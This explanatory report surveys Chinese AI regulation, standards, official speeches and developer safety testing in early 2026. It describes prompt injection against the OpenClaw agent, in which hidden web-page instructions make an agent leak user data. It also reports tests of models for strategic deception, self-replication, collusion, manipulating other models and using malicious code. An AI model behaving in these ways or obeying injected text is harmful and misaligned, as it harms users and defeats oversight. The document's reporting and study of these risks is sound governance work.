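# AI Safety and Governance in China, January to March 2026

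## Who governs AI in China and what rules stood at the start of 2026

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. At the start of 2026, its government regulated AI through a small set of rules for online services, which several ministries issue jointly, and through technical standards drafted by committees of officials, academics and company engineers. Most of the binding rules concern what chatbots and image generators show the public. More serious dangers, such as AI that helps people build weapons or that its operators can no longer stop, appeared mainly in guidance documents, plans for future standards and company pledges.

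### Regulators, committees and industry bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead AI regulator and also oversees the internet and data. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator in all three fields. CAC writes binding rules, usually with other ministries, and companies must file their public chatbots with it.

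The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs those rules and has its own standards programme. In December 2024 it set up an AI standards committee with a working group on safety and governance. The committee's draft plan of March 2025 was to finish a list of standards within two to three years, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. The list includes a standard on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision.

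CAC and MIIT can bind a company. The four bodies that work around them cannot, at least not on their own authority:

- TC260 is the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards and most of its AI safety standards. It belongs on paper to the Standardization Administration of China, which issues the finished national standards, but it works under CAC.
- CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, also sits under CAC. Its staff help to write AI standards and guidance.
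- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under MIIT. In November 2025 it published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine of them medium risk and two high risk, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* recounts. CAICT is also a founding member of CnAISDA, the network that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes.
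- The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry body that works with CAICT and gathers company pledges.

The best-known of those pledges dates from December 2024, when 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed AIIA's AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund safety teams, test their own models by attacking them, and study the risks of agents. CAICT then asked each company to report by 15 March 2025 on how it was keeping the commitments, but companies that don't report face no penalty.

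### From law to pledge

| Layer | Example at the start of 2026 | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law | Binding |
| Ministry measures | Generative AI measures (2023), labelling measures (2025) | Binding |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on the format of AI labels | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services | Voluntary on paper, expected in practice |
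| Technical document | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance |
| Industry pledge | AIIA's AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary |

The laws in the top row are general laws on networks and data, though the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI. A separate AI Law is now a more distant prospect. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned only advancing legislative work for AI's "healthy development", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) noted. China therefore regulates AI mainly through the ministries' measures.

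On 10 July 2023, CAC and six other government bodies issued the main rules for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English version, 2023) limits the rules to services for the public in mainland China. CAC therefore cannot use these rules to regulate a powerful model that a laboratory trains and keeps in-house until the laboratory offers it to the public.

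The duty that matters most to developers is in Article 17, which requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The article does not specify whether filing must come before launch, but in practice a model must pass CAC's filing before its developer can legally launch it, according to China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and politics. Regulators punish violations under existing laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

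The measures do not specify what a security assessment consists of, but a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does. The Standardization Administration and its parent agency issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, so the first quarter of 2026 was the first full quarter under it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, sets out the procedure. The provider samples each source of training data, rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filters what remains. It then tests the finished model, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks listed in the standard. According to China Media Project, the test questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the provider must refresh monthly.

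Companies could in theory ignore a recommended standard. But they have to submit their keyword lists and test sets when they register, so Concordia AI calls this standard and two companion standards on training data "de facto requirements". This standard's drafters include CNCERT and some of the companies assessed against it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Baidu.

The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. They do not include the risk that a model might deceive its operators, copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. TC260 had asked providers to watch for such long-term risks in a preparatory document of February 2024, but it dropped the passage from the draft standard three months later and did not restore it.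 A pass mark of 90 percent suits content moderation, where a single bad answer usually does limited harm, but it would be very low for weapons instructions.

In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng argued that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could simply add a test for them to the self-assessment that developers already submit. By the end of 2025, they had not added one to the standard.

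Labelling is the second main duty. On 14 March 2025 CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Providers must put implicit labels in the file data of synthetic text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and certain services must also add explicit labels that users can see. Platforms that distribute content must check for the labels, and app stores must check that apps comply, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools to do so, according to *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. The standard GB 45438-2025 sets the format of the labels, including where the letters "AI" go. It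 is mandatory, whereas GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary.

### *Anquan*, frontier risk and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", or protection from accidental harm, and "security", or protection from deliberate harm, so English versions of these texts differ in which word they use. GB/T 45654's own English title is "Basic security requirements", but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mostly with unforeseen problems and less with sabotage. In early 2025, SESEC (2025) referred to TC260's "AI Security Governance Framework". Eight months later, SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) used "Safety" for the next edition of the same document.

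*Anquan* also covers the political security of Communist Party rule, and this ambiguity leads to different readings of the policy. Sheehan and Singer see growing Chinese attention to catastrophic risks of the kind that worry Western researchers. China Media Project thinks such readings wrongly infer a shared aim from a shared word. It points out that ten of the 17 companies behind the AIIA pledge also contributed to GB/T 45654, which puts political content at the top of its list. Its researcher asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.AI) replied with statements about government policy and named no programme, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some and praised official initiatives. One question is too little to measure anything, but it illustrates the kind of answer that a filing regime built on this list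 can reward.

Later evidence about regulators supports the sceptics. After visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that contacts close to the regulators took "safety" to mean security and information control. In other official documents, however, the same word also covers loss of control, so neither translation settles what a given text is about, and the harms it lists are a better guide than its title.

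*Frontier risk* is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, through misuse or loss of control. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese usage is less settled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a machine ceasing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. In a November 2025 report, CAICT listed models that resist alignment with human values and AI that becomes self-aware as "frontier risks". It gave self-awareness and loss of control "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very great but was unlikely in the near term.

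### The 2025 framework and the plan for standards

TC260 covered these risks at greater length in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. CNCERT organised the drafting under CAC's guidance, according to a CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework is not binding and pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. Version 2.0 was the current edition throughout the first quarter of 2026. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to the index of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

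The first edition, from September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third group for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy demand, and introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". A regulator is to assign the grade based on how capable the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Within ten days, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this scheme into a formal standard.

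To address loss of control, the framework recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation, and it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported. Wang was writing on CAC's own website, where harsh criticism would be unlikely. The framework sets no threshold at which a developer must use such a switch and includes no test of whether the switch would work.

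The passages on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are a bigger change. Sheehan and Singer describe them as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. The drafters warn that a flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. To address the spread of flaws, they recommend assessing it more thoroughly. Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying, and it does little about malicious models. The drafters also recommend keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, which would still have some effect after release, when the developer can no longer control what users do.

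One precedent suggests that some of this may become binding. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) setting out the standards needed to implement the framework. TC260 took comments on the draft from 26 January to 21 February. By SESEC's count, the draft covered 24 documents, of which TC260 had published 16 and was developing eight. Within nine months, some of the labelling standards were in force. Sheehan and Singer infer that China turns guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does.

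Labelling, though, fitted a long-standing official concern with online content. The draft System also included plans for standards on loss of control, alignment and agent safety, but these were further from completion. Concordia AI could not establish whether anyone was working on one of them, a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control. Under TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, published a week after Framework 2.0, companies are to sort incidents into four levels of severity and report significant ones to regulators. The incidents covered are harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines.

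### Concordia AI as a source

English-language readers get much of what they know about these documents from Concordia AI, which describes itself as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Its newsletter covers official acts, diplomacy, technical papers and the views of Chinese experts, and links to many of the originals. Few other English publications follow all of these, and the official texts can be slow to appear. CSET (2025) complained that China's standards body often withholds the full text of new standards for months. TC260 uploaded GB/T 45654 two months after it was issued, and CSET's English translation is dated 28 May 2026.

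Concordia AI is also a participant in the field it reports on. It co-wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and hosts a forum at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. It also tests models from 15 developers for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Because Concordia AI wants China to take frontier risk seriously, it has a reason to notice each sign that China does. Readers can correct for this fairly easily, since the newsletters usually set out the facts of an event apart from its "implications" and also report disappointments, such as the missing passage in GB/T 45654.

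Where a primary text exists, it is a better authority than Concordia AI or other secondary sources. For example, China Media Project, a critic of the optimistic reading, attributed GB/T 45654 to CAC and dated it to March 2025, but the standard's cover lists two other agencies and a date in April.

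## Laws, official warnings and standards

China's amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, Article 20. The standing committee of the national legislature first debated the amendment in September 2025, according to the legislative history in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). Some members, local authorities and members of the public then asked for a response to the rapid spread of AI, and lawmakers added the article before the committee adopted the amendment on 28 October.

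### Article 20 and the higher fines

In the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, Article 20 commits the state to:

- support basic research in AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms
- build infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power
- improve ethical norms for AI
- strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision
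- promote the "sound development and application" of AI.

A second paragraph commits the state to support new ways of managing cybersecurity and to use AI and other new technologies for protection.

Concordia AI reads the article as a policy signal that creates no new duty for developers, partly because it is in the law's chapter on support and promotion. The text supports this reading, since the state is the subject of every clause and none of the amendment's penalty articles refers to Article 20. The article may still matter later because Chinese ministries normally cite a national law as the basis for their own measures. CAC or MIIT could cite the clause on risk monitoring and supervision if they decide to regulate the most powerful models.

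The higher fines do fall on companies, but they punish lapses in network security and content control, whether or not AI is involved. Regulators begin with a warning and an order to correct the problem, to which they may add a fine. The amounts then rise with the harm:

| Conduct (fines in RMB) | First tier | Refusal to correct, or more serious cases | Severe consequences | Particularly severe consequences |
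|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network operator neglects security duties (Article 61) | 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | 2–10 million |
| Operator of critical infrastructure neglects security duties (Article 61) | 50,000–100,000 | 100,000–1 million | 500,000–2 million | 2–10 million |
| Network operator fails to stop, remove or report prohibited content (Article 69) | 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | No separate tier | 2–10 million |

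The amended Cybersecurity Law caps fines for neglecting security duties at RMB 10 million (about US$1.43 million). The old maximum was RMB 1 million for operators of critical infrastructure and RMB 100,000 for everyone else, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*. The Library of Congress says the new cap applies to operators of critical infrastructure and gives RMB 2 million as the maximum for other operators. However, Article 61 of the law applies the top tier of fines to both, although its example is critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

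A chatbot company is more likely to face the maximum fine under Article 69, which covers prohibited content. The article also allows regulators to suspend the business, close its app, revoke its licence or fine the managers responsible up to RMB 1 million. A suspension would hurt a company as large as Alibaba far more than the fine.

The amendment also extends the law's reach abroad. Previously, people and organisations outside China were liable only for attacks and similar acts against China's critical infrastructure. Article 77 now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments can freeze the assets of those responsible.

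### Enforcement

Article 20 places no duty on companies, so regulators could not penalise them under it and had to base any penalty in the quarter on another legal text. For example, CAC's February action against unlabelled AI content falls under the 2025 labelling measures.

On 2 April, after the quarter ended, MIIT and nine other institutions issued binding measures on ethics, one of Article 20's subjects. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries dropped that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

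Legal texts are good evidence of what officials want to be able to punish, but much weaker evidence of how often they punish anyone or what they would count as a "particularly severe" consequence. Companies' own disclosures help a little. Before Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant with half a dozen or more AI rules, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The warning shows that Zhipu took the rules seriously, but it is little evidence of actual penalties, because prospectuses list every risk that lawyers can think of.

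The experts quoted in the article expect restraint. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that China does not want strict rules to weaken companies' incentives to innovate. Graham Webster of Stanford said officials have to consider whether enforcement would damage business. But regulators can tighten control without fining anyone, and a count of published penalties would miss this. For example, they slowed approvals for automated driving after a March 2025 crash killed three students in a Xiaomi car that was using its "assisted-driving" mode.

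### The draft rules on AI companions

Companies can also influence draft rules, and some large technology firms have won changes, according to a Hong Kong lawyer quoted in the same article. On 27 December 2025, CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning AI that behaves like a person. The draft covered services offered to the public in mainland China but not in-house systems or products for users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Makers of companion chatbots could seek changes until comments closed on 25 January, a deadline reported by Scientific American.

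The definition was broad, covering services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that almost any general chatbot can do this if a user prompts it. They doubted that CAC wanted to burden every chatbot and expected a technical standard to specify which chatbots the definition covered.

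Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed that a conversation should count as emotional interaction if it meets two of three tests: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, those readings affect its answers, and it responds in a "structured empathetic style". TC260 had already called for submissions for an accompanying standard.

The draft's main requirements were:

- **Reminders.** Providers had to alert users that they were talking to an AI when they first used the service, when they logged in again and when they showed signs of dependence. A similar reminder was due after two hours of continuous use, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*.
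- **Dependence.** Providers had to assess users' emotions and reliance on the product, within the limits of privacy, and intervene in cases of "extreme emotions or addiction". Emotional companionship services had to let users leave as soon as they asked.
- **Self-harm.** If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation. For minors and elderly users, the provider also had to reach a guardian or emergency contact.
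- **Minors.** A guardian had to consent before a minor used an emotional companionship service, and could then limit some uses and receive summaries of the chats. The service had to switch to a "minor mode" when it suspected that a user was under age.

Singer and Sheehan thought a different provision would burden companies most. It would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations, whereas existing standards let companies collect this data unless users opt out. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, warned that the human takeover could make a crisis worse, because a stranger would suddenly join a conversation the user thought was private.

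California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, also requires reminders, but after three hours instead of two. It allows users to sue for damages, whereas the Chinese draft relied mainly on CAC for enforcement. The protection the Chinese rules give therefore depends on how closely CAC checks compliance.

### A companion chatbot in February 2026

Suppose a company offered a companion chatbot to the public in mainland China in February 2026, and a 15-year-old user mentioned self-harm after talking to it for three hours.

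The company had to comply with the Cybersecurity Law, which carried new fines, and with the laws on data and personal information. It also had to follow the 2023 generative AI measures, which included a filing requirement, and the labelling measures. In practice, it also had to test its model against GB/T 45654, although that standard is officially voluntary.

These AI rules barely addressed the conversation itself. The 2023 measures included a vague call to prevent addiction, but according to Singer and Sheehan, no details or enforcement followed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found only limited guidance on companion services in China's earlier AI rules. China already restricted minors' gaming time and required mobile internet providers to offer a minor mode. The companion draft was its first attempt to apply such measures to AI.

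The two-hour reminder, the human takeover and the call to a guardian were still proposals. Article 20 addressed the state, and Framework 2.0 listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk but was not binding. The company could have ignored all of these in February without breaking an AI rule.

CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July. It covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. In a crisis, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but a human no longer has to take over the conversation.

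CAC eased the provisions that would have been hardest to carry out at scale, but the agencies made the rules for minors stricter. Providers must offer separate modes for different age groups and get parental consent for users under 14. They may not offer any minor a virtual partner, a virtual family member or another virtual intimate relationship.

### What Xi Jinping said in January

Xi spoke to senior officials about the risks of new technology twice in January. The first time was on 20 January, at a Central Party School session for ministers and provincial leaders. He called AI an "epoch-making" transformation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Four days later Xinhua, the state news agency, disclosed that the balance between AI's development and its security risks had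 featured prominently at the session, as the research firm Trivium China noted.

The New York Times article, citing state media, reports that Xi used the same "epoch-making" language in a speech in "late January" and warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". The article does not mention the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. The matching phrase suggests that the article describes the Party School speech.

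On 30 April, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a milder text of that speech, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026). In it, Xi says AI brings "potential hidden dangers" (潜在隐患) that call for better governance, but the text contains neither the "epoch-making" phrase nor a warning about loss of control. Either the editors cut the passage or state media drew on other remarks.

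The second occasion was a Politburo study session on "future industries" on 30 January, where Yu Xiaohui of CAICT briefed the members. The official readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, does not mention AI. Its only mention of danger is Xi's call for officials to "guard against related risks". The government's English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), is equally general.

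*Qiushi* later published the full speech, which goes further. Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with new risks, including "loss of control of technology" (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026) lists the main fields as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G. Only embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines, is plainly about AI.

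The full text therefore supports Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published after Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026, she wrote that the January warning to the Politburo concerned future technologies in general. She considered the July speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The Party School speech, as state media reported it, may be an earlier case, but the published text does not confirm this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reports that a state media commentary linked AI to loss of control after a leadership study session, but a commentary carries less authority than a speech by Xi.

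### The response to OpenClaw

Within a week of the Politburo session, officials were dealing with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that was spreading quickly in China. Because an agent acts on its user's behalf, a mistake or an attack can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot.

MIIT acted first. On 5 February its National Vulnerability Database, which tracks software flaws, warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

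CNCERT followed in mid-March with a fuller warning. It described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make the agent, for example, leak its user's data. It also listed malicious plugins, known software flaws and the risk that the agent would misinterpret what its user wanted.

A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The manual, named after OpenClaw's nickname, warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual's name drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

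After these warnings, CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 also released a draft of a non-binding practice guide that covers installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, and choosing a cloud service to run it on.

Most of these warnings concern familiar cybersecurity problems, such as leaks and malicious code. CNCERT's warning that agents may misunderstand instructions comes closest to loss of control, since this can cause harm even without an attacker.

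After the quarter, TC260 published a broader, 90-page report on agents. The report covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It recommends measures including limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI sees this as a shift from ad hoc warnings to a more systematic approach. China was already drafting standards for agents before OpenClaw spread, so the episode probably sped up existing work more than it started new work.

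### TC260's AI Safety Working Group

On 20 March, during the OpenClaw warnings, TC260 announced WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled most of TC260's AI safety work, alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which studies frontier risk. His four deputies are officials and specialists from institutions that deal mainly with network security and policing: CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

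At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 had not updated its January 2025 plan for such standards since it issued Framework 2.0, so Concordia AI expected a revised plan to be among the group's first tasks.

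The priorities for 2026 that TC260 published on 4 April were more practical:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- the security of human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- AI safety guardrails
- data security and personal information.

Loss of control and biological weapons are not on the list. Work on agents or guardrails could address them, but the titles do not require it. TC260 could write the standard that the companion rules need under the item on human-like services. Zhou's speech is evidence of what the chair wants, but the list is a better guide to what the group would draft first. Concordia AI has since joined WG9.

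### The debate over a general AI law

None of the quarter's acts gave China a general AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) argued for one in an essay that Concordia AI covered in late 2025, though he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers had reached no consensus on the question. He described the existing rules as fragmented and weakly implemented, and argued that AI's systemic risks are too great for China to develop first and regulate later. He also wanted a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI systems.

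In spring 2026 the group at CASS set out ten changes for the next version of its unofficial draft "AI Model Law". One concerns the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Developers would have to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Another would extend these duties to agents. The group had published only a summary, so the exact thresholds and penalties were unknown.

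Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), who wrote a rival draft in 2024, raised similar concerns in an article on research priorities. They argued that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and they named misuse and loss of control among these risks. CUPL has invited several scholars who helped write the CASS draft to contribute to its work, which suggests the two groups are converging.

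On 9 April, a third group, at Nanjing University, published a 13-page "AI Basic Law", less than half the length of the other two drafts. It would set principles and leave the details to later rules. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and classify a system as high-risk if its capacity for automated decisions or mass dissemination could trigger systemic risk.

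These drafts show that extreme risks have entered mainstream legal debate in China, but none is a government bill. Two articles in state media that April argued against a general law. One said that "conditions are not ripe", and both reflected the worry that a comprehensive law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Scholars were still producing drafts in October 2026, according to the index of Concordia AI's newsletter.

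## Developers' risk frameworks, pledges and test results

China had no law on extreme AI risks in force in early 2026, so its developers could largely decide for themselves how to manage them. Many foreign competitors had published a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Most likely, no Chinese commercial developer had one on 31 March. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the US AI-testing group METR, lists twelve developers with frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and South Korea's Naver, but no Chinese ones. The list is older than March 2026, so a Chinese company could have published a framework during the quarter, but Concordia AI reported none in its newsletter on those months.

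A safety framework does not guarantee much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the frameworks of twelve developers a median score of about 18 percent and found that their commitments were often too vague to predict what a company would do. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Still, outsiders can hold a company to a published framework and notice when it changes.

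### The Shanghai framework

China's closest equivalent was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published version 1.0 in July 2025. For each risk, they consider where people use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

They derive two kinds of threshold from this. A red line is an outcome they consider intolerable, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome and serves as an early warning. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

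The laboratory applied the thresholds to 18 models in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven risk areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while helping to develop AI
- self-replication
- collusion between agents, for example to commit fraud.

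No model crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for deception and self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are not regulators, so the framework, including its instruction to suspend development in the red zone, binds only companies that adopt it.

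### Listing documents and the agent pledge

Zhipu and MiniMax had to describe their risks to investors when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January. Zhipu listed on 8 January and raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), and MiniMax listed a day later (Wang and Forster, 2026, *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*). Concordia AI welcomed the two listing documents as a new source on how large Chinese developers talk about safety.

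Press coverage of Zhipu's prospectus concentrated on regulation. Besides the general warning about compliance, Zhipu told investors about the burden of content censorship, data security rules and limits on military use, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. The Biggish is a weak source, since it appears to mistake the sum Zhipu raised for the company's value. A prospectus is more reliable than a pledge because companies can face legal action for misleading investors. But its purpose is to describe dangers to shareholders, so it can omit many dangers to other people.

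In early February, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety through AIIA, which had worked on agent standards before OpenClaw spread. Concordia AI mentions the pledge but does not name the signatories or give the terms. AIIA has since focused on the cloud providers that host OpenClaw, collecting good practices from them and running security tests.

By signing, 13 companies showed that they were willing to associate themselves with agent safety. Showing that any of them changed a product would require other evidence, such as outside tests or progress reports like those CAICT requested after the 2024 pledge.

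### Shanghai AI Laboratory's February tests

The most detailed tests of the quarter came from Shanghai AI Laboratory. On 15 February, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas, leaving out collusion and, more surprisingly, biological and chemical risks. It described current risks as "manageable", but its overview table no longer assigns risk zones, so readers cannot easily compare the results with those from 2025.

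The researchers list 13 models that were available by 31 January. Eight are Chinese: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The other five are two from Google and one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. No experiment used all 13. The tests of cyberattacks, persuasion and unsafe code covered the ten models in the table below.

| Model | Cyberattack score (0–1) | Shifted another model's opinion | Manipulated another model's vote | Used malicious code despite a safety reminder |
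|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.335 | 98.8% | 77.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.280 | 82.6% | 65.3% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.190 | 95.5% | 87.5% | 64.5% |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 (ByteDance) | 0.170 | 82.2% | 94.4% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 0.166 | 97.1% | 83.6% | 60.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 0.161 | 98.8% | 92.7% | 2.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.153 | 95.3% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
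| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.075 | 90.7% | 91.7% | 89.2% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 0.063 | 89.0% | 71.4% | 86.8% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.012 | 92.2% | 79.2% | 70.0% |

The researchers name the models and describe their methods, so other laboratories can try to repeat the work. Such tests cannot show how a developer behaves or how its product performs with the filters it adds for public use.

**Cyberattacks.** Each model controlled an agent that tried to break into simulated systems. The 32 tasks ranged from a single vulnerable machine to networks of several machines and targets behind a firewall. Each model had five attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, and Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best of the Chinese models. None completed the longest attack, which required moving from one network into another.

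The results for defended targets are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues wrote that no model got past a firewall, but in their table Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each succeeded against one of the three defended targets. If the text is right, those three models' total scores are each about 0.07 too high, though Claude and GPT-5.2 would still lead. The researchers also named Seed-OSS-36B as the lowest scorer, although Grok-4 scored lower. They concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks was still low, but that conclusion applies only to the models of January 2026.

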